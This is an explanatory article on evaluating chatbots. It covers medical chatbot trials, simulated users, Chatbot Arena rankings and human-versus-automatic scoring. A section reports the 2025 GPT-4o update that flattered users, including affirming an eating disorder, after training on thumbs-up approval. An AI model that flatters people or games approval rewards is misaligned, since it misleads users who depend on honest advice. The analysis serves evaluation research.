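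The high agreement concerns only the type of reply, not its content. In the basic question-and-answer test, any answer passes, even a false one. The rules may also not reflect what users want. Models passed only 21.2% of the tests that called for repetition, usually failing because they paraphrased instead. A paraphrase would be annoying on a noisy phone line, but someone who types "What did you say?" can still see the previous message and may well prefer one.

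### Whether narrow criteria make judges more valid

None of these medical studies had the same raters grade the same answers with both broad and narrow criteria, so the rubric is only one possible reason their results differ. The studies also differ in language, judge model, and how much guidance and evidence the judge had.

Narrow criteria are likely to help because they leave the rater less to judge. Rating the "possible extent of harm" from 1 to 5 requires a rater to imagine what a health worker might do with the answer and decide how bad that would be, whereas a rater can check whether the answer tells the parent to go to hospital just by reading it. Physicians make the difficult medical decision once, when they write the criterion. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses yes-or-no criteria for professional reasoning, the best judge's kappa with experts was 0.605, about the same as the experts'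 kappa with each other (0.589).

However, some of the improvement comes from chance agreement, which is more likely when there are fewer grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between judges and people rose from a macro F1 of around 0.55 to around 0.73 when graders had two grades to choose from instead of three. If all grades were equally common, random guessing would score 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two, so much of the rise could have come from chance. Shorter scales also don't always increase agreement. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use stored memories, compared scales of different lengths and found that three model judges agreed most on a five-point scale.

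Clearer criteria can also increase agreement among judges without increasing their agreement with people. Han and Kim took the criteria for rating news summaries that five judges disagreed on most and had a language model rewrite them. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. The new wording presumably led the judges to interpret each criterion the same way, but not necessarily the way the experts did.

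Examples seem more useful than extra rules. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that representative examples and added context increased agreement between people and model judges, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. In the German hospital study, detailed rules increased every judge's average error on scales, while sample ratings reduced it for three of the models.

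Overall agreement with experts isn't always the best basis for choosing a model judge. Pakull and colleagues had judges look for errors in letters to patients. The judge that found the most errors the experts considered major or critical, 90% of them, had the lowest overall agreement with the experts because it raised so many false alarms. A hospital might still choose that judge to decide which letters a doctor should check.

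A narrow criterion can also be wrong, which makes even perfect agreement on it worthless. Hisada and colleagues found that some HealthBench criteria made no sense in Japan after translation, because they assumed foreign emergency numbers, medicines or insurance rules. A physician and a model judge could agree that a reply fails to mention a Brazilian ambulance number, although a Japanese patient needs a different one. Adapting the criteria changed 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified ones, while simply regrading the same replies changed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly similar, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. A reply also loses no points for a dangerous mistake that nobody thought to list.

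## Medical chatbots that were accurate alone and failed with users

The clinicians and model judges in Rwanda rated written answers. A high rating doesn't show that someone with symptoms would get the same answer from a chatbot, or act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. The three models in the study did well alone, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

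Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key.

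The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searched the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. Each group supplied 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

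The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
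| Participant chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action (where to seek care) in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of their choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

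### Where the accuracy was lost

Much of the loss happened before the model answered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended Australia's emergency number to a participant in the UK. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) includes the message from one of them, who reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested that this was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other participant was correctly told to seek emergency care.

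Accuracy fell further when participants chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The figures for the models' suggestions are approximate, because GPT-4o extracted the conditions from the transcripts.

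Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). This fairly describes the 16 incomplete messages. But the chatbot's suggestions are also part of the problem, because someone without medical training will find it hard to choose well when two out of three are not on the doctors' list.

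The scoring may exaggerate the drop from 95% to about a third. A list counted as correct if it contained one match, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants kept theirs short. The question about the course of action is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one choice. On that question, GPT-4o and Command R+ alone still did significantly better than any group of chatbot users, but Llama 3 did not.

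### Exam questions on the same conditions

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the accuracy of its users.

The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for the course of action. High exam scores mostly didn't identify the scenarios where users would do well, which makes it hard for developers to allow for the gap. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

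MedQA's exam questions already include the important symptoms and list the possible answers. The model doesn't have to get information from a user, and no user has to interpret its reply, so the benchmark leaves out both steps at which participants lost accuracy.

The evidence that exam scores are too high is stronger than the evidence that they are uncorrelated with users' results. Random variation can hide a real correlation when a condition has few questions. Pneumonia and anaemia had 40 questions each, but tinnitus had only six, so one more correct answer would raise a model's tinnitus score by 17 percentage points.

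### Simulated patients

The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in total, and then answered the two questions.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

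The simulated patients' scores also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action, the regression slope was 0.33 for GPT-4o, so when simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on a scenario, people scored about 3 points higher. The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, all three slopes were slightly below zero. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates have wide margins of error, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

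One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o can't ignore its medical knowledge when instructed to. It may mention the symptoms a doctor would want to hear about, or pick out the best suggestion in a reply.

Simulation can also exaggerate the benefit of an improvement. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, developed short videos that taught people in China how to use a health chatbot. In a test with virtual patients, the videos raised a score for awareness of one's health needs by 1.25 points. In a trial with 2,113 people, the average score was 2.95 for those who used the chatbot with the videos and 2.34 for those who used it without them, a gain of 0.61 points, or about half the gain in the simulation.

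Testing with people can be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the final sample, before platform fees and the cost of replacing some participants after technical faults. The doctors' time spent on the scenarios and answer key would have added to the cost, but a simulation needs those too.

### Simulated customers

Customer-service tests have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues ran 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 crowdworkers as customers, and again with 31 language models in that role. The agent, GPT-5.2, passed τ-bench's database check in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did. The crowdworkers' own judgements of whether a task had succeeded often differed from the result of the check.

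The customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to serve than the human ones. About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer had to identify themselves to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, whereas simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

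GPT-5.1, acting as a simulated customer, also overrated the agent when it filled in the survey that people had answered. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the task had been completed.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to filter the human data, keeping only conversations in which it judged that participants had played their roles and answered the survey properly. One researcher labelled 51 conversations and judged 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40. If it tended to reject terse or uncooperative customers, the real gap between people and simulations is larger than the study reports.

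Better instructions did not easily make the simulated customers more realistic. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, partly because it now expressed too much uncertainty. More capable models were not consistently better at imitating customers either.

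Training simulated users on real people's messages has had mixed results. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users wrote longer messages with fewer grammatical errors and were more easily satisfied than real users. UserLM, a model trained on real messages, generally came closer to real behaviour. But a version of UserLM did poorly in the τ-bench study, where it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Imitating how people write is apparently easier than playing a customer with a specific problem.

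Simulations can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. By design, its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

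Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks was to be expected, because five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible. Chance can't explain the drop on the moderate tasks, since it would not normally pull their success rate so far below the average.

Testing with a single simulated customer also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error across the levels of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer.

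### Newer models and real symptoms

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. According to The Star, OpenAI responded that its current models are significantly better than the one in the study. Newer models do have more knowledge, but the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so more knowledge could improve that figure only slightly. Newer models would help more by prompting users for missing symptoms and explaining which suggestion is most likely.

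Advice on the course of action had more room for improvement. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases, without users. The best version was right 74% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall. Only a repeat of the UK experiment with current models could show how much of the gap remains when people use them.

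There is good evidence that chatbots are more accurate when they ask users more questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let users lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed them about their symptoms. They could check the results for 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, and a fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own questions.

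These people had real symptoms, which makes the result more convincing than another test on written cases. But the result concerns only the information that reaches the model. The study counted a chatbot as correct if the diagnosis appeared among its top five suggestions, and did not measure whether users could pick the right one. An interview could fix the incomplete messages in the UK study and still leave people with a confusing list of diagnoses.

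The UK participants were acting out scenarios, which could have affected the results in either direction. A patient in pain has more reason to read the reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25 to take part. A real patient can also answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they lie down. But the participants had a clear written description and were not frightened, while a real patient may struggle to describe an unfamiliar symptom.

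The study measured success by accuracy against doctors' answers. This score counted calling an unnecessary ambulance and dangerously staying at home as equally wrong, although the researchers reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately. A program matched the conditions to the doctors' list, allowing for small differences in spelling. In a hand-checked sample of 200 answers, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two, so matching errors probably explain little of the result. The score doesn't measure what would have happened to a patient who followed the advice.

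### Trials in which chatbots helped

Chatbots have helped patients when the task was different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report for the doctor. The chatbot ran on a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family, so better results did not require a newer generation of models.

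Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.44 without it. The chatbot asked the questions, and a specialist decided what to do with the answers, so patients didn't have to judge which symptoms mattered or choose among possible diagnoses.

The trial measured the doctors' time more convincingly than the quality of care. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time increased. They also knew whether they had used it, which may have influenced their ratings. Doctors rated the chatbot's reports far above the control reports for coordinating care (3.69 against 1.73), but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

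Medical training may also help people use a model well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students could presumably recognise a plausible diagnosis more easily than the UK participants.

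Patients can benefit from help with a more limited task, such as deciding what to ask a doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 667 US adults used a chatbot that guided them through preparing for a visit, and 135 used an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. Afterwards, 73.8% of respondents in the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the other group. Clinicians who didn't know about the study design also rated the guided preparation as comprehensive more often (67.2% compared with 50.6%). Every participant used a chatbot, so the study shows the benefit of guidance but not whether using a chatbot is better than using none.

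The clinicians' ratings and the patients' own ratings were not significantly correlated. However, the researchers tested whether correlations exceeded 0.30, so a smaller correlation could still exist. Neither set of ratings measured what happened at the appointment. The researchers sent a follow-up survey two weeks later, but received answers for only 95 of the 866 conversations.

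## The 2025 ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Users in a trial had liked the new version, but it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

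About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

### A reward for approval

To build a chat model, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, as well as whether users like the replies.

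The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

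A new signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Neither signal has changed, but above a weight of 40% on approval, training favours flattery.

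The thumbs data were reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Among ordinary replies, approval and quality therefore tend to go together. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and both fixing mistakes and praising the user raise approval. Once the obvious mistakes are gone, praise may be the easier way to raise it. The score then becomes a weaker measure of quality, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Here the ratings came from people, but the same problem affected the systems trained against a model judge.

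### Good results and a few doubts

Before the launch, OpenAI used stored prompts to run automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the tests used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although the company was researching related issues such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that people liked the update. But the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so approval in the test was weak evidence of quality, just as a high BLEU score is for a system trained to maximise BLEU.

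The doubts came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

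The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

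Giving expert testers more weight is sensible, but one case can't show how accurate they are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and testers may have felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. To find out how reliable their doubts are, the company would need to record them for every release, including the ones that go well.

### Approval, ratings and outcomes

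"Human judgement" can refer to at least four kinds of evidence, and OpenAI's accounts include only two of them.

| Evidence | What it records | In the GPT-4o case |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | A user's reaction straight after a reply | Favoured the update |
| Crowdworker's rating | A paid person's answers to set questions about a conversation | Not reported |
| Expert's rating | A trained person's view of whether the behaviour meets a standard | Some doubts |
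| Measured outcome | What happened to the user later | Not reported |

Users' momentary approval conflicted with expert judgement. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and start a business may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up, and that rating stays in the data even if the business fails a year later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover that the advice was bad. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a person may remain satisfied with a chatbot that keeps confirming a false belief.

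User feedback helped expose the fault and was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. Unlike a thumbs-down, which is only counted, a written complaint can describe what is wrong with a reply.

### How the rating task changes the result

Ratings from paid workers avoid some of these problems because the workers aren't asking about their own lives, but the results can depend heavily on the rating protocol. Smith and colleagues tested several protocols on the same chatbots. When workers picked between two replies at each turn, BlenderBot seemed more human than a version without dialogue training in 93% of conversations. When workers compared finished conversations, the figure was 54%. The protocol also determined whether BlenderBot came out slightly behind a smaller model or ahead of it on overall preference.

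Even the same clicks can give different results, depending on how they are counted. BlenderBot won 80% of the individual choices against the version without dialogue training. When the researchers left out each chatbot's first reply and gave each conversation to the model that won more turns, the figure rose to 93%. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one may misjudge the size of the difference.

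The wording of the question sometimes made little difference. Workers who chose between replies gave similar results whether they were asked which reply they preferred, which sounded more human or which was more interesting. The researchers could not tell whether the models differed in the same way on all three qualities or whether the workers interpreted the questions alike. If workers mostly report how much they like a reply overall, a paper that presents the three scores as separate findings has less evidence than it appears to.

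Small habits can also affect ratings. BlenderBot did very badly against the smaller model on the first reply, possibly because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Workers comparing long and short replies often used words such as "information" and "detailed" to explain their choices, but the task did not require them to check whether the details were true.

Trained experts tend to agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, according to research that Smith and colleagues cite, but the clinicians in Rwanda showed that expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Experts are also harder to recruit, which makes their ratings harder to reproduce.

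Published evaluations often leave out details that another team would need to repeat them. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* examined 20 papers on open-ended dialogue systems. Two had no human evaluation, and two of the other 18 did not say which qualities people had rated. A score of 4 out of 5 for an unnamed quality can't be compared with other scores, because it could refer to fluency, relevance or enjoyment.

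### Polished answers that are wrong

Raters who don't check facts may reward an answer for sounding right. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, re-examined 500 votes from the Chatbot Arena website and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer to a question about *The Wizard of Oz* made up a line for Dorothy. Surge AI argues that voters favour answers that look impressive, with formatting and emojis, over correct ones.

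Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are worse than paid labels. How bad a 52% disagreement rate is depends on how the company counted ties, because random votes would disagree half the time without ties and two-thirds of the time with them. The experts who voted on MT-Bench answers disagreed with each other on 37% of first-turn pairs when ties counted. That is lower than Surge AI's 52%, but it shows that some disagreement is normal even among careful raters.

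Customer-service tests provide more independent evidence that a chatbot can make a good impression even when it fails. In the study by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, readers couldn't tell failed conversations from successful ones without seeing the company's database. A visitor to Chatbot Arena is in a similar position when asking about an unfamiliar subject.

### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena is the best place to study these problems on a large scale. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of "Model A" and "Model B", and can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence the visitor's choice.

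Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents. The site therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a score R so that the differences in score predict the votes as closely as possible. On the usual scale, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

| A's lead in points | Expected share of wins for A |
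|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

Two models can be ranked without being compared directly, provided that a chain of other comparisons connects them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this depends on several assumptions. The comparisons must be an unbiased sample, and if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must tend to beat C. The last assumption can fail if, for example, A is better at coding and C at poetry, and the prompts change over time.

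To reduce the influence of presentation, the operators can add style to the calculation, much as evaluators correct model judges' verdicts for length. With θ for a model's strength and x for a feature such as the length of its answer, the log-odds of A winning become

log(p / (1 − p)) = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ(x_A − x_B)

The votes determine both the models' strengths and γ, the effect of the feature. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 57% of votes because its answers are longer. The correction removes the lead of about 50 points that this model would otherwise have. LMArena, as the operators then called themselves, said they were working on such controls for both style and sentiment.

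If longer answers win because they are more complete, this correction also removes credit they deserve. It does not catch false statements either, since a made-up quotation can be as long and as neatly formatted as a real one. Sentiment control is closer to what was needed in the GPT-4o case, but a reply can endorse a bad plan in a neutral tone.

### The Llama 4 entry

In early April 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI's update, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users. Surge AI reports that the leaderboard version answered "what time is it?" with bullet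 points, bold text and emojis.

Even if every vote was sincere, the rank did not apply to the model people could download. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, had also become suspicious of the site when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but did worse when he used it. That is only one user's experience, and his tasks may differ from those of most voters.

At the end of the month, Singh and colleagues reported that the problem affected more than one entry. Some companies could test many versions privately on the site and publish only the best result. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

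Choosing the best of several scores gives an advantage even when all the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what a margin of ±20 implies. The best of 2 identical versions will then score about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

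The researchers tried this on the site by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that a policy published in March 2024 let any company test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error. The second point is correct, but it doesn't refute the researchers, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from ordinary chance differences like this 17-point gap.

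The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues estimate it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is more believable as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. Arena also agreed that, when a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

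If voters really prefer the version a company picks, new votes don't remove its advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best models, and LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing helps companies optimise for people's preferences. Selecting for votes improves a model if voters reward correct and useful answers, but if they also reward flattery or emojis, it makes those more common too, as using thumbs-up data apparently did at OpenAI.

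Private testing also gives companies more of the site's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human votes. That objection is fair, but the limited benefit on other tasks suggests that the model had learned to suit one kind of test.

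One disagreement mostly disappears when open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, are counted as open. Arena said the paper had put open models' share of the site's data at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

Both parties had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed the site was showing them too rarely. The operators were defending a leaderboard they soon turned into a large business.

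### Arena in late 2026

The site has been called Arena since January 2026. By June, according to its own figures, it had collected over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, so most conversations end without a vote. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). If the companies Arena ranks are also its customers, outside checks like the one in 2025 become more important.

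The leaders are now very close together. In the ranking for the first week of September, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points. All of the top ten had at least 1492, so the leader should win only about 52% of votes against the tenth model. Tens of thousands of votes make these scores precise, but a two-point lead is no reason to choose one chatbot over another, and even a clear lead would not show that its answers are more accurate. IT之家 warns that the scores reflect users' preferences and are not a test of ability.

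Voters' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses the site to study this, because many of its models stay fixed for months while the public keeps judging them. If people become harder to please, a chatbot's approval rate can fall even if its answers are as good as before. This affects pairwise rankings less than thumbs-up rates.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, the site's founders, had called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their presentation *Chatbot Arena*. The company has since added measures of factual accuracy and of how well models complete tasks. In October 2026 it released an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

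### Testing for flattery

Automatic tests can detect some kinds of flattery. In one simple test, the chatbot answers a factual question twice, once when asked neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong answer. The score is how often it changes a correct answer to agree with the user. Each question has a clear right answer, so the test needs no human rater.

But the GPT-4o update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and evaluators have no stored answer to compare such replies with. A person or a model judge has to decide whether a reply was supportive or merely agreeable. The judge needs explicit criteria, since the small judge in the DailyDialog experiment gave a chatbot higher scores as it became excessively agreeable.

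*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) applies this approach to a wider range of behaviour. It tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, in categories that include honesty and non-manipulation, and checked the AI-based scores against human judges. It found that a single general factor accounted for much of the variation between models, so a model that does well on one behaviour tends to do well on others. An overall score is therefore useful for comparing models, but it would be risky to infer from a good one that a model doesn't flatter.

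A company that runs tests of this kind before release and acts on the results is less likely to miss such an obvious change again. The tests are less certain to catch flattery that builds up over weeks of conversation with the same person. The withdrawn update would be a good check on any new test. If the test didn't score the update clearly worse than the version it replaced, OpenAI would have little reason to rely on the test.

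## Combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores

Many teams compare an automatic score with some human ratings, decide that the match is good enough, and then report only the automatic score. They could instead use both to estimate the average human rating, which is the figure they want to know. The automatic scores reduce the number of human ratings needed for that estimate.

### Correcting the automatic average

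Suppose a model judge gives 1,000 of a chatbot's replies an average of 4.2 out of 5. People rate another 50 replies, chosen at random, and give them an average of 3.6. The judge gives the same 50 an average of 4.1, so its scores are about 0.5 points too high. Subtracting this from 4.2 gives a corrected estimate of 3.7.

In general, with n rated replies and N further replies that only the judge has scored,

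Estimate = average automatic score on the N replies + average of (human rating − automatic score) on the n replies

This estimate is unbiased, whatever the size or cause of the metric's bias. Over many repetitions with new random samples, the first term would average out to the metric's true mean, and the second to the true human mean minus the metric's true mean. Adding them cancels the metric's mean and leaves the true human mean.

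The sample must be random, however. If people rate only the conversations that users complained about, the correction measures the judge's error on complaints, which may be quite different from its error elsewhere. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data have this problem because users choose what to rate. A team also needs new human ratings for each chatbot, since a judge that scores long replies too highly will overrate a long-winded chatbot more than a terse one.

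The method corrects only the average score. The judge's score for any single reply stays as unreliable as before, and if the human raters mistake polished wrong answers for good ones, the estimate will be wrong too.

### How many ratings this saves

There is another way to arrive at 3.7. The judge gave the 50 rated replies 4.1 and the others 4.2, so the sample was probably slightly worse than usual. The human average of 3.6 therefore needs to go up by 0.1. If the metric is weak, though, much of that 0.1 may be noise, and it is better to add only part of it:

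Estimate = H + λ(A_N − A_n)

H is the average human rating, A_N is the average automatic score on the further replies, A_n is the average automatic score on the rated replies, and λ is a weight. Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 ignores the metric. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because A_N and A_n have the same expected value.

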